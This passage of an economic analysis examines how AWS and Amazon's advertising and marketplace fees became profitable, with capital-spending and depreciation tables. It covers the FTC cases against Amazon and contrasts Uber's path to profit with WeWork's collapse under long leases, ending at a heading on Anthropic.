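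Buying in bulk lowers the price of machines, and Amazon's suppliers give it volume rebates on equipment as well as on goods for its shops. Amazon has also designed its own chips. Graviton, a general-purpose processor introduced in 2018, gives customers up to 40% more performance for their money than rival processors, according to Jassy. He expects Trainium, the AI chip, to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital expenditure at scale and to add several percentage points to the operating margin on inference, compared with using other companies' chips. Jassy has a commercial interest in promoting these chips. They also cannot explain the 25% margin of 2016, two years before Graviton was introduced.

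The software probably explains more of that early margin. A customer who rents a database from AWS pays for the program and its upkeep as well as the server, and Amazon can sell the same program to the next customer at little extra cost. According to Jassy's letter, AWS did not initially plan to offer a database, and its first attempt at one failed to attract users. Its later databases became central to millions of customers' applications, which also makes those customers slower to leave. Amazon does not publish profits for each service, so outsiders cannot divide the margin between software and plain computing.

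Amazon passed much of the fall in its costs on to customers. Storing a gigabyte for a month cost 15 cents in 2006 and 2.3 cents by the end of 2016. A cloud provider can cut prices without much strain on its margin when hardware gets cheaper at the same pace, but in 2014 prices fell faster than hardware costs. Google lowered its cloud prices sharply that spring, and Amazon followed within days, cutting storage prices by about half on average. AWS's revenue slipped from $1,050 million in the first quarter to $1,005 million in the second, and its margin before stock-based compensation dropped from 23.3% to 7.7%. By the third quarter of 2015, the margin had recovered to 25.0% and revenue had doubled.

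That recovery is better evidence of AWS's strength than its high margins, because it came after a rich competitor challenged AWS directly on price. The margin fell again in 2022, from 35% early in the year to 24% by the end, as customers who paid by use cut back and growth slowed from 37% to 12%.

### Six years before a comparable rival

Microsoft announced its cloud in October 2008 and opened it for general use in 2010, four years after Amazon launched S3. Even then it mainly hosted finished applications, and customers could not rent plain virtual machines from it as they could from EC2. Google offered a similar platform in 2008 but did not rent out virtual machines until 2012. Amazon therefore had about six years before another large technology company sold a close substitute for EC2.

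Older software companies had a reason to hesitate, because they depended on licences that customers paid for whether or not they used them, and hourly pricing threatened that income. They also had little evidence that AWS was succeeding. According to Jassy's letter, AWS's run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled to a full year) was $58 million three years after launch. Dave Brown, who joined the EC2 team in 2007, remembered friends there telling him that it took in "tens of dollars every single day". Amazon did not publish AWS's profits until 2015, nine years after the launch.

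AI developers have not had a lead like the one AWS had. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google and Anthropic introduced rivals in March 2023. On Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, Jassy predicted that six to eight leading models of similar quality would exist side by side within two or three years (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). If so, none of their developers would have such a lead. Jassy has an interest in that outcome, because AWS sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service.

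### What the rest of Amazon paid

Amazon has not published AWS's profit or loss for any year before 2013. AWS may well have lost money at first, and it could have lost hundreds of millions of dollars from 2006 to 2012 without outsiders noticing. It could not have lost billions a year, because Amazon as a whole made an operating profit in each of those years and, before 2010, spent less than $400 million a year on all its buildings, equipment and software, including warehouses. AWS was profitable every year from 2013 on.

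Growth used more cash than AWS earned. Jassy explains in his letter that Amazon pays for land, buildings, power and servers 6 to 24 months before it can bill a customer for them. The strain was greatest around 2014, when a senior colleague opened a review of AWS's plans by asking, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?"

Amazon's headline free cash flow left out part of that strain because the company obtained much of its equipment through capital leases. Amazon received the equipment at once and paid for it over several years. The purchases never appeared in capital expenditure, and the repayments counted as financing. Amazon also published a stricter measure that treated leased equipment as if the company had bought it with cash. The next table gives both measures in billions of dollars. Small repayments on other leases account for the rest of the difference between them.

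| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 6.84 | 11.92 | 16.44 |
| Capital expenditure | −4.89 | −4.59 | −6.74 |
| Free cash flow | 1.95 | 7.33 | 9.71 |
| Equipment obtained through capital leases | −4.01 | −4.72 | −5.70 |
| Free cash flow with leased equipment counted as bought | −2.19 | 2.49 | 3.86 |

The stricter measure fell to a low of minus $2.3 billion in the year to September 2014 and was positive again a year later. Not all of the equipment was for AWS, so the cloud business's own shortfall is unknown. Leasing companies financed some of the equipment, and Amazon raised $6.5 billion of long-term debt in the year to March 2015, far more than the shortfall. Credit from the retail business's suppliers also helped, as it had in the early years. At the end of 2014 Amazon owed them $16.5 billion and held only $8.3 billion of inventory.

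Amazon's retail business supported AWS with cash and with a balance sheet that lenders trusted. But the sums were small compared with Amazon's $89 billion of sales, and AWS was already reporting a profit when it needed the money most.

### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

The same cycle has returned on a much larger scale as Amazon builds data centres for AI. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and capital expenditure is net of sales and incentives.

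| Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Free cash flow for the year to June 2026 was minus $7.6 billion (Amazon, 2026), so most of the decline came in a single quarter. Amazon had planned to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and raised this to $220 billion in July. Analysts had expected $206 billion, and managers attributed the increase mainly to data centres, servers and networking equipment for AI (S&P Global, 2026). *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reported that the total also covers robots, chips and satellites. Amazon's shares fell 7% in late trading after the October results, although the company had just announced the highest operating margin in its history, 13.9%. Bezos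 had described this combination of rising earnings and shrinking cash in his 2004 letter.

Jassy says Amazon has been through this before and liked the results. The proportions support his comparison, since the recent outflow is about a quarter of Amazon's cash from operations, while the outflow in 2014 was about a third by the stricter measure. But the earlier shortfall ended because spending levelled off. Amazon's purchases and leased equipment together rose by only 5% in 2015, while AWS's revenue rose by 70%. Amazon now expects capital expenditure to increase significantly again in 2027. Even if AWS grows by 40% in both 2027 and 2028, as Jassy forecasts, cash will recover only if spending grows more slowly than the income from earlier spending.

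Jassy also compares how quickly AWS's AI services and AWS itself grew. The AI services had a run-rate revenue of more than $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about three years into the AI boom. That was nearly 260 times the run-rate revenue of all of AWS three years after its launch. The comparison leaves out capital spending. Amazon spent $373 million on all its property in 2009, whereas AWS alone added $41.5 billion of property in the first quarter of 2026. AI services made up about a tenth of AWS's sales that quarter, which Amazon (2026) put at $37.6 billion, although much of the new equipment was not yet generating revenue.

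Contracts reduce the risk that it never will. By the October call AWS had $578 billion of signed orders still to deliver. Jassy mentions a commitment of more than $100 billion from OpenAI in his letter, and Anthropic is another very large customer. Some of AWS's future revenue depends on whether AI developers can pay their bills, so its order book is weak evidence that those developers will become profitable.

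### How long a server lasts

AWS's reported profit also depends on how long Amazon assumes its servers will last. A longer assumed life reduces the depreciation recorded each year and raises profit, with no change in cash. Amazon lengthened the assumed life from four years to five in 2022 and to six in 2024. Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* quotes Amazon's estimate that the 2024 change cut that year's depreciation by $3.2 billion, mostly at AWS. If the entire reduction had been at AWS, its margin for the year would have been about 34% without the change, instead of 37%.

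In 2025 Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some servers and networking equipment from six years back to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI. The change added $1.4 billion to depreciation and lowered AWS's margin by roughly one percentage point. A company that wanted only to flatter its profits would not have made this change, which suggests that Amazon found six years too long for some of its equipment.

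The estimate of servers' useful life matters more as spending grows. Depreciation on every $100 billion of servers is $16.7 billion a year over six years, $20 billion over five and $33.3 billion over three. If AI chips turned out to be worth running for only three years instead of five, the extra $13.3 billion a year per $100 billion would reduce AWS's operating income by nearly a fifth at its latest quarterly rate. Most of Amazon's AI chips are too new for anyone to know how long they will be worth running.

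## Amazon's advertising and seller services

Amazon's other high-margin income comes from companies that want to reach people already shopping on its website, so it needs far fewer servers than AWS. Since 2000, Amazon has let outside sellers list their goods beside its own. By the second quarter of 2023, they accounted for 60% of the units sold there, according to the *Complaint* (2023) that opened the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s antitrust case against Amazon.

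These sellers set their own prices. They pay Amazon a selling fee, charged by the month or by the item, and a referral fee, which is a percentage of the price. Sellers who want Amazon to store and deliver their goods also pay a fulfilment fee. Most sellers also pay for advertising, mainly for a place in Amazon's search results.

### What Amazon earns from one sale

Suppose a desk lamp sells on Amazon for $40. Amazon might buy the lamp for $27 and resell it. Or an outside seller might own the lamp and pay Amazon a 15% referral fee ($6), which is a common rate, plus $8 for fulfilment.

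The seller can also pay to appear near the top when somebody searches for a lamp. Sellers bid for each click, and Amazon long told them that the winner paid just enough to beat the next bidder. In an example from its training materials, three sellers bid 75, 60 and 45 cents, and the first won and paid about 61 cents, according to Value Added Resource's *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges*. If one click in ten leads to a sale, that seller spends about $6.10 on advertising for each lamp sold this way.

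The next table compares the three cases. Amazon's costs in it are invented for illustration.

| | Amazon sells the lamp | An outside seller sells it | An outside seller advertises and sells it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon receives | $40.00 | $14.00 | $20.10 |
| Cost of the lamp | −$27.00 | – | – |
| Storage, packing and delivery | −$8.00 | −$8.00 | −$8.00 |
| Website, payments and returns | −$3.00 | −$3.00 | −$3.00 |
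| Running the advertising system | – | – | −$0.60 |
| Left for Amazon | $2.00 | $3.00 | $8.50 |
| Share of what Amazon receives | 5% | 21% | 42% |

When Amazon sells the lamp itself, it keeps 5% of the price, about its operating margin in 2003. It keeps a dollar more if another seller sells the lamp on its marketplace, and it doesn't have to buy any stock. The advertisement adds $5.50, nearly twice what Amazon earns from the marketplace sale alone. Amazon can also collect that $5.50 on its own retail sales, because the brands that supply it buy advertisements too.

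The seller in the last column pays Amazon half of the price. The FTC similarly says that the fees force many sellers to pay close to 50% of their revenue. Knox (2026), in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, also puts Amazon's share at around half, partly based on his own organisation's research. But not all of this is profit for Amazon. In the example, $8 of the $20.10 covers the cost of storing and delivering the lamp, which the seller would otherwise have to pay somebody else to do. Also, not every order follows a click on an advertisement. If half of them did, the average payment would be $17.05, or 43% of the price.

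### Why the advertisement earns so much

Amazon already has an audience for these advertisements, because shoppers come to buy something and type what they want into the search box. A television channel has to buy programmes to attract viewers, few of whom want the advertised product at that moment.

Amazon spends almost nothing to show one more advertisement on a page it is already sending. Choosing the advertisement costs more, but still much less than delivering an item such as a lamp. Amazon says that hundreds of thousands of advertisements can compete for a single search, and that its software cuts them to fewer than a thousand before ranking them by relevance and bid.

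The larger, hidden cost of advertisements is lost sales. An advertisement pushes down a product that the shopper might have preferred, and if the shopper gives up, Amazon loses the sale. The FTC, Amazon's opponent in court, alleges that Bezos told the advertising team in 2016 to show more advertisements because the profit outweighed the sales lost through worse search results, Courthouse News reported. Even if the allegation is false, any shop that sells places in its search results faces this trade-off.

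Amazon can also see whether an advertisement led to a sale, since the click and the purchase happen on the same site. It sends advertisers hourly results for each search term, so they can work out what a click is worth. Suppose the lamp costs its seller $14. After paying Amazon $14 in fees, the seller has $12 left. If one click in ten leads to a sale, the seller can bid up to $1.20 a click without losing money. If several sellers of similar lamps make the same calculation, they bid up the price of a click until most of that $12 goes to Amazon.

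Amazon's advertising and seller services depend on shoppers, whom the company had spent years attracting with low prices and cheap delivery. It introduced Prime in 2005 at $79 a year. The FTC's complaint quotes a former employee who worked on the subscription as saying the aim was "changing people's mentality so they wouldn't shop anywhere else". Amazon put its first advertisements in the shop in 2006, when the retail business was already profitable and did not need advertising to survive. OpenAI also has a large audience and has begun to put advertisements in ChatGPT, but it must pay for compute each time a user asks a question.

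### Revenue, and estimates of the profit

For years Amazon reported advertising within a line called "Other", as it had done earlier with AWS. It first published advertising revenue separately in February 2022, with figures back to 2019. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Advertising revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 12.6 | – |
| 2020 | 19.8 | 57% |
| 2021 | 31.2 | 58% |
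| 2022 | 37.7 | 21% |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 24% |
| 2024 | 56.2 | 20% |
| 2025 | 68.6 | 22% |

Other fees from outside sellers, including referral and fulfilment fees, came to a further $156 billion in 2024.

Advertising revenue was $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which Xinhua reported as growth of 11% on a year earlier. The rate was reduced because Amazon had moved Prime Day, its annual sale, from July to June in most large countries. *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11%* (Rijo, 2026) noted that advertisers had spent $172 million more in the second quarter than in the third. Combining the two quarters removes the effect of the move and gives growth of about 18%. Growth is still slowing somewhat, as Amazon expects a rate in the high teens for the fourth quarter, against 22% a year earlier.

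Amazon does not publish its profit from advertising. The FTC obtained figures for it but redacted them in the public complaint. The agency later released a version with fewer redactions, but Amazon's revenue from advertising and seller fees was still hidden, according to The Spokesman-Review.

Outsiders can estimate the margin on Amazon's advertising from the margins of companies that earn most of their revenue from ads. In 2024 the Google division that includes search and YouTube had an operating margin of about 40%, and Meta's was about 42%. At 40%, Amazon's advertising would have made an operating profit of about $7.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The true margin could be higher, because Google pays phone makers and browser companies to send it searches, while most of Amazon's shoppers come directly. It could also be lower, because some of Amazon's ads run during films and sport,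 which are expensive to buy.

Another way is to calculate what each possible margin would imply for the rest of the company. Amazon reported that its North American and international divisions, which include the shops and nearly all the advertising, together earned $10.3 billion that quarter on sales of $156 billion. Subtracting advertising at each margin gives these results, again in billions of dollars.

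| Assumed advertising margin | Advertising profit | Left for everything else outside AWS | Margin on those other sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.9 | 4.4 | 3.2% |
| 40% | 7.9 | 2.4 | 1.8% |
| 50% | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.4% |
| 60% | 11.8 | −1.5 | −1.1% |

If advertising's profit margin were above about 52%, the rest of the two divisions would be losing money. This is possible because they also bear the costs of new projects such as Amazon's satellites and its Zoox robotaxis. On any of these assumptions, advertising supplies more than half of Amazon's profit outside its cloud business, though it accounts for about an eighth of sales there.

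Neither method can determine how much of Amazon's delivery cost should be assigned to advertising. If fast, cheap delivery brings shoppers to the site, then part of its cost goes toward attracting the audience that advertisers pay to reach. Assigning that part to advertising would lower advertising's margin and raise retail's, but Amazon's total profit would not change.

### The case that the fees reflect monopoly power

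The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon on 26 September 2023, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies in the markets for large online shops that sell many kinds of goods and for the services these shops provide to sellers. The FTC treats Amazon's fees as evidence of monopoly power and quotes a seller as saying "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it."

High fees would normally attract a cheaper rival. If another marketplace charged the seller of the lamp $4 less, the seller could offer the lamp there for $36, earn as much as before and draw customers away from Amazon. The FTC alleges that Amazon searches the internet for such discounts and punishes the seller, for example by removing its offer from the "Buy Box", where shoppers click to buy. Fewer than 1% of purchases come from offers outside that box. So the seller charges $40 in both places, shoppers have no reason to switch,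 and the rival gains little from its lower fee.

Until 2019, Amazon's contracts barred American sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere. Since 2015, Amazon has used an automatic system that disqualifies offers from the Buy Box when it finds a lower price on another site, according to an FTC motion described in *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026). The FTC and the states put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year.

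The FTC's other main complaint is about the Prime badge, which sellers need to reach many of Amazon's customers and can get only by using Amazon's fulfilment service. The FTC argues that this requirement makes it more expensive to sell the same goods on other sites, because sellers could otherwise use one independent warehouse for every site. It also accuses Amazon of using a pricing program, Project Nessie, to raise prices. Amazon told Courthouse News that the program was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it had scrapped the program years earlier.

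In its reply to the antitrust case, Amazon describes fulfilment and advertising as optional. It says its fulfilment fees are on average 30% lower than what other large logistics companies charge for standard shipping, and 70% lower than the charges for comparable two-day services. It defends its pricing rules as a way to keep customers' trust. If the delivery comparison is fair, it is a good answer to the charge that Amazon overcharges for fulfilment, but it does not justify the referral fee or the price of advertising.

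It is harder to judge whether advertising is really optional. Digiday highlighted the FTC's claim that shoppers are 46 times more likely to click on advertised products than on others. Much of that gap must come from advertisements filling the top of the page, and sellers probably also advertise their better products. The figure therefore does not measure what one seller would lose by stopping, but it is still a strong reason not to be the only seller who stops.

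Amazon tried to end the case early, but in 2024 Judge John Chun in Seattle let it proceed, dismissing only a few of the states' claims, Fortune (2024) reported. He will decide it without a jury, and will consider remedies separately if he finds Amazon liable. The trial is now due to start on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*, but that date may move again. Amazon and the FTC argued in court over whether delays to a separate California trial should push it back, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*. Both sides filed answers to each other's last major pretrial motions on 25 November 2026, and their replies are due on 23 December. No court has yet ruled on whether Amazon broke the law.

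### The dispute over advertising prices

In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states brought a second suit against Amazon, which directly concerns its advertising margin. They allege that Amazon secretly stopped running the auction it had described to advertisers. PPC Land stresses that this is a consumer protection case, not an antitrust one, so the FTC can win without proving a monopoly.

The dispute is about what Amazon calls a soft reserve price, its own estimate of what a placement is worth. An advertiser who bids more than the soft reserve pays the reserve, and one who bids less can still win but pays its full bid. In the lamp auction, a soft reserve of 70 cents would raise the winner's price from 61 cents to 70. A reserve of 80 cents would raise it to 75 cents, the winner's full bid. Advertising would then cost the seller $7.50 for each lamp sold instead of $6.10, and nearly all of the extra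 $1.40 would be profit for Amazon.

The FTC says that advertisers paid their full bid for Sponsored Products, the advertisements within search results, between 30% and 40% of the time in 2021 and about 80% in 2024. Advertisers believed that they would usually pay less than their bids, so they bid more than they would have in an auction where the winner pays its own bid. The FTC quotes internal documents that refer to an "invented auction participant".

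Amazon answers that advertisers never pay more than they bid, that reserve prices are common in the industry, and that it has told them since 2018 that they could pay up to their full bid. It adds that the average winning bid fell 50% from 2019 to 2024, while the average price of a click stayed flat after inflation and clicks became more likely to lead to a sale.

These figures support the FTC's case on one point. If winning bids halved and prices did not fall, the share of their bids that winners paid must have at least doubled. An advertiser who bid $2 and paid $1 in 2019 would now bid $1 and pay all of it. Amazon says that its software now favours relevant advertisements over high bids, so the reserve stops good placements from selling too cheaply. Even if this is true, Amazon may still have misled advertisers about the price.

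Value Added Resource puts the alleged surcharges at more than $20 billion. That is about 7% of Amazon's worldwide advertising revenue from 2019 to 2025, so most of the revenue would remain if the FTC won. The effect on profit would be proportionally larger, because a surcharge adds almost nothing to costs. If the advertising margin were 40%, $20 billion would be nearly a fifth of the profit from advertising over those years.

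## Uber and WeWork, two earlier companies defended by the Amazon comparison

Uber, the ride-hailing company, and WeWork, which rented out shared offices, both compared themselves to Amazon while they were losing billions of dollars. Uber later became profitable, and WeWork went bankrupt. The comparison did not help predict which would succeed. A better guide was how much each company's costs would fall if it lost its customers.

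### Who made the comparison

In February 2018, Uber reported a loss of $4.5 billion for 2017. The next day, its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told a Goldman Sachs conference, "Cars are to us what books are to Amazon." According to TechCentral, he expected further losses as Uber moved into food delivery, freight and other kinds of transport. He said Uber could make a profit by shedding its newer businesses, but would miss promising opportunities.

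Uber repeated the idea to investors a year later, as it prepared to go public. Kathleen Smith of Renaissance Capital, a firm that studies new listings, thought this wise. She said in a story carried by SupplyChainBrain that a company with no earnings to discuss had "better have a plan to talk about a platform", because investors would not otherwise be comfortable with the losses.

In July 2019, WeWork's co-founder and chief executive, Adam Neumann, rehearsed his pitch for a handful of Wall Street analysts and compared WeWork to Amazon when it sold only books and music. He said WeWork would expand from desks into education and exercise, as Amazon had from books. He hoped that a valuation of $65 billion would look modest beside Amazon's $900 billion. Business Insider's *'Masa is a Jedi'* (2019), drawing on reporting by Fast Company, said that Masayoshi Son, who ran SoftBank, WeWork's biggest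 investor, had helped craft the pitch.

Neumann also said that WeWork could be profitable but was choosing to expand, according to Business Insider's *WeWork's CEO explains*. Khosrowshahi had said almost the same of Uber. Both men were therefore claiming that their companies met McDonald's test, which was that a company should have a way to become profitable if forced to. Such a claim is easy to make, so an investor had to look for evidence in the accounts.

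### Uber's bet on scale in each city

Uber was betting that its cost per trip in a city would fall as the service grew. Suppose a driver will work for $30 an hour and a typical fare is $16. If the driver gets two trips an hour, Uber has to pay $15 for each and keeps $1. If there are enough riders nearby for three trips an hour, Uber has to pay only $10 for each, so it can keep $6 or cut the fare to attract more riders. Having more drivers also shortens the wait, which brings in more riders. Uber called this a "liquidity network effect" in the prospectus for its share sale.

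Until a city reached that point, Uber subsidised both riders and drivers. Quartz's *Famously unprofitable Amazon has nothing on Uber* reported that in 2018 Uber gave customers $1.4 billion in discounts, refunds and credits, and paid some drivers more than the fare. Uber also spent $457 million on self-driving cars that year. Wolf Street (2019) calculated that Uber's operating losses over the three years to 2018 came to $10 billion. Uber made a net profit of $997 million in 2018, but only because it had sold some of its businesses abroad.

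There were good reasons to doubt the bet. Uber's prospectus listed low switching costs and low barriers to entry among the risks. Donnelly, a blogger who writes about cities, noted that Uber's share of American ride-hailing had fallen from 78% to 67% in two years, and that he and many others checked which app was cheaper. Stratechery's *Uber Questions* argued that Uber's larger share should in theory give it lower costs and a better service than Lyft, its main American rival. But drivers can work for both companies. When Uber pays to recruit a driver who also works for Lyft, Lyft's customers wait less too, so Lyft gets some of the benefit of Uber's spending.

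### How Uber reached a profit

The self-driving work cost about a seventh of Uber's average operating loss in those years, so ending it could not have made the company profitable by itself. In 2020, when the pandemic had cut demand for rides, Uber handed the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. It also passed its rental bicycles to Lime and cut thousands of jobs. Operating losses continued for two more years.

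Uber had its largest annual net loss in 2022, when it lost $9.1 billion, 29% of its revenue. Horan (2023), a transport consultant and persistent critic of Uber, put the cumulative losses on its continuing operations at more than $33 billion. But the 2022 net loss made the business look worse than it was. The operating loss was only $1.8 billion, and most of the rest was a fall in the value of Uber's stakes in other companies, some of which it had received in exchange for its foreign businesses. The next year Uber made its first annual operating profit, $1.1 billion (City AM, *Uber reports first ever full-year operating profit*).

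Comparing the costs in 2018 with those that Uber reported for 2025 shows where the improvement came from.

| Cost as a share of Uber's revenue | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cost of trips and deliveries, including insurance | 50% | 60% |
| Sales and marketing, including rider discounts | 28% | 9% |
| Research and development | 13% | 7% |

Uber's direct costs grew faster than its revenue, partly because it now counts whole fares in Britain as revenue and the drivers' pay as a cost. The gain came from marketing spending, which rose from $3.2 billion to $4.9 billion while revenue more than quadrupled. Marketing grew more slowly than revenue partly because of scale and partly because Uber ended discounts, which raised prices for riders. Uber's accounts do not separate the two effects.

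McCormick's Not Boring essay says that Uber was right about network effects and ended up as the only company with the right network. The evidence is mixed. In Uber's *Q4 2025 Prepared Remarks* (2026), Khosrowshahi said that the 20 largest American cities produced 30% of its American bookings but only 25% of the profit. If the density of drivers and riders fully explained Uber's profits, the big cities should have had the highest margins. Weaker competition in smaller places may matter as much. Khosrowshahi was trying to reassure investors about robotaxis, which are spreading first in large cities, so he had a motive to stress profits made elsewhere. He also said that transport would not be a "winner-take-all" market.

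In 2025 Uber had operating income of $5.6 billion on revenue of $52.0 billion. Customers spent $193 billion on rides, meals and freight through Uber that year, so its operating income was $2.88 for every $100 they spent, a margin about as thin as a grocer's. In the third quarter of 2026 Uber earned $1.4 billion on revenue of $14.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

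Uber's free cash flow in 2025 was $9.8 billion, much larger than its operating income. About $2.7 billion of it was money set aside for accident claims that Uber had not yet paid. This works rather like Amazon's credit from suppliers, although Uber has to keep much of the money in restricted accounts. Another $1.8 billion came from paying staff in shares instead of cash. Without these two items, free cash flow would be $5.3 billion, close to operating income. In 2024 Uber announced a plan to buy back up to $7 billion of its shares, at first to offset some of those it was giving to staff (Fortune, 2024).

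Uber also sells advertising, as Amazon does, but on a smaller scale. Restaurants and shops pay for prominent places in its delivery app, and by early 2026 all its advertising was bringing in well over $2 billion a year, up by more than half. Advertising came to just over 2% of the value of delivery orders. Delivery earned 3.6% of that value in the last quarter of 2025 on Uber's adjusted measure, so much of delivery's profit may come from advertising. But rides earned $2.0 billion that quarter on the same measure, compared with $0.9 billion for delivery. Rides, Uber's original business, are still its most profitable, whereas cloud computing overtook Amazon's original business. Khosrowshahi's remark about cars and books implied that rides would be overtaken too.

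Uber has not yet earned back what it lost. Its accumulated deficit (total past losses minus total past profits) fell from $20.7 billion at the end of 2024 to $10.6 billion at the end of 2025. About half of that drop came from a $5.0 billion tax benefit, an accounting entry for the future tax savings from past losses.

### WeWork's leases

WeWork leased whole floors for many years, fitted them out, and rented desks and offices to customers for much shorter periods. Suppose it leases a floor with room for 200 desks at $100,000 a month. Staff and cleaning add $30,000 a month, and the $2.4 million spent on walls and furniture adds $20,000 a month when spread over ten years. At $900 a desk per month, the floor breaks even with 167 desks rented out, or 83%. If a rival wants the same floor and WeWork has to offer $125,000 a month to get it, the floor breaks even only with 195 desks rented out, a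 level hardly any office operator could maintain for years.

McCormick saw this while working for a competitor. His employer often bid for the same spaces, and when it compared its own projections with the rents WeWork had agreed to pay, he found that some sites could not make money at any plausible level of revenue. WeWork also built custom offices for customers who signed for only two years, and paid brokers a full year's revenue as commission, so a customer who left after two years had in effect paid for only one. McCormick's employer had lost those bids, and his claim covers only certain sites. But Neumann has since admitted that he lost control of the company's economics in 2018 and 2019.

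In 2018 WeWork lost $1.9 billion on revenue of $1.8 billion. It blamed the losses on opening new buildings, a defense one might also make for Lee's coffee chain. It also published a profit measure that left out much of the cost of opening and promoting its buildings. But each new building like those McCormick describes added a loss that would continue as the building aged.

The long leases made this worse. In mid-2019 WeWork owed landlords about $47 billion in future rent, while its customers had committed to pay it about $4 billion. It published these figures that August, when it applied to list its shares. Investors objected to the losses, the business model and Neumann's control of the company. WeWork had been valued at $47 billion in January, but could now expect only a fraction of that. It also risked raising less than the $3 billion it needed to get $6 billion of bank loans. Neumann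 stepped down, WeWork withdrew the share sale, and SoftBank rescued the company with $9.5 billion.

Then the pandemic emptied WeWork's offices. If WeWork rents out only 140 desks on our imaginary floor at $700 each, it takes in $98,000, less than even the lower rent of $100,000. Uber's trips also collapsed, but Uber did not have to pay drivers for trips nobody took, and the drivers owned the cars. WeWork still owed the rent. It finally listed in 2021 by merging with a company already on the stock market, lost $4.6 billion that year, and filed for bankruptcy in November 2023. Neumann faulted his successors, according to Fortune's *WeWork's ousted founder Adam Neumann fires subtle shots at his successors* (2023), but WeWork had signed most of its leases while he was in charge.

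An AI developer that contracts to buy compute for years ahead and sells subscriptions by the month has the same mismatch as WeWork. The danger depends on whether the developer could resell unused compute, and at what price.

### The losses compared

The next table compares Uber and WeWork with Amazon and Tesla, another company whose supporters pointed to Amazon. The totals for Uber, Tesla and WeWork come from Buntz's *The Burn Rate Hall of Fame*, and the figure for Tesla's worst year comes from Tully. The worst year is the one with the largest loss in dollars.

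| Company | Total loss | Measure and end point | Worst year | Share of that year's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $3.0 billion | Net losses before first annual profit, 2003 | $1.4 billion (2000) | 51% |
| Uber | $31.7 billion | Net losses before first annual profit, 2023 | $9.1 billion (2022) | 29% |
| Tesla | about $10 billion | Negative free cash flow before first annual profit, 2020 | $4.1 billion (2017) | 35% |
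| WeWork | $20.7 billion | Net losses before bankruptcy, 2023 | $4.6 billion (2021) | about 180% |

Tesla's figures are not comparable with the others because they measure cash and include the cost of its factories. Amazon's total would be more than $5 billion in today's money.

Total losses do not separate success from failure, since Uber lost one and a half times as much as WeWork. Losses relative to revenue are a better guide, at least for WeWork, but they can also mislead, since Uber's 2017 loss was 60% of its revenue, worse than Amazon's in 2000. Investors also did not know what the total losses would be when they made the comparison. Gizmodo's *Here's What Could Sink Uber, According to Uber* reports that Uber had an accumulated deficit of $7.9 billion just before it listed, so about three-quarters of its losses were still to come. OpenAI's net loss for 2025 alone was larger than Uber's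 total losses.

### How often loss-making companies recover

Amazon is a poor guide to a loss-making company's odds because people defending such companies compare them to Amazon, which survived, rather than to failures such as Pets.com. Jack Ciesielski, an accounting expert whom Tully interviewed in 2019, complained that investors were comparing the new cash burners "not with the failures of the dotcom era but with the survivors". Webvan lost $610 million between 1998 and 2000, and Pets.com lost about $150 million before it collapsed. Each lost less than Amazon did in 1999 alone.

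Losing money was also too common to distinguish the companies that would succeed. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) reports the share of American technology companies that were profitable when they listed. It was 91% in 1980 and half in 1997, the year Amazon listed. In 1999 and 2000, when 631 technology companies listed, it was 14%. In 2025 it was 24%.

*The path-to-profitability of Internet IPO firms* (Jain, Jayaraman and Kini, 2007) began with 325 internet companies that listed between January 1996 and February 2000. The necessary data were available for 160 of them, nearly all American and most unprofitable when they listed. Only 59 of the 160, or 37%, later reported even one quarter of operating profit. Because this measure ignores depreciation and interest, and a single profitable quarter was enough to count, the share that became durably profitable must have been lower.

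Half of the 59 reached their profitable quarter within three quarters of listing. Amazon took more than four years, so it was slow even among those that became profitable. Jain and colleagues also found that venture-backed companies were less likely to become profitable. They suggest that venture investors had reasons to list their companies too early during the boom.

*Today's Startups Are Doing Much Worse Than Those of the Past* (Mind Matters, 2025), by the business scholar Jeffrey Funk, lists 23 American companies founded between 1975 and 2004 that spent at least two years among the 100 most valuable. The median company on the list turned profitable in its fifth year and Amazon in its tenth. Only Gilead, a drug maker, took longer. The list makes Amazon look like an exception among successful companies, but it leaves out failures, so it cannot show what happens to companies still losing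 money in their tenth year.

An earlier article on the same site, Mind Matters' *Where Have All the Profitable Startups Gone?* (2020), used these figures to cast doubt on Uber and Tesla, which were still unprofitable after 10 and 17 years. Tesla made its first annual profit in 2020, and Uber followed in 2023. Both kept raising money in the meantime, and Uber had raised about $19 billion before it listed. Most of the companies that Jain and colleagues studied could not do this, because funding dried up after the crash of April 2000. Jain and colleagues describe how eToys, an online toy shop, missed the date by which investors expected a profit. Its shares fell, it could not raise more money, and it went bankrupt. The 37% therefore partly reflects how long investors were willing to wait, and more of those companies might have lasted long enough to make a profit if money had been easier to raise.

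## Anthropic: high margins on use and heavy spending on research

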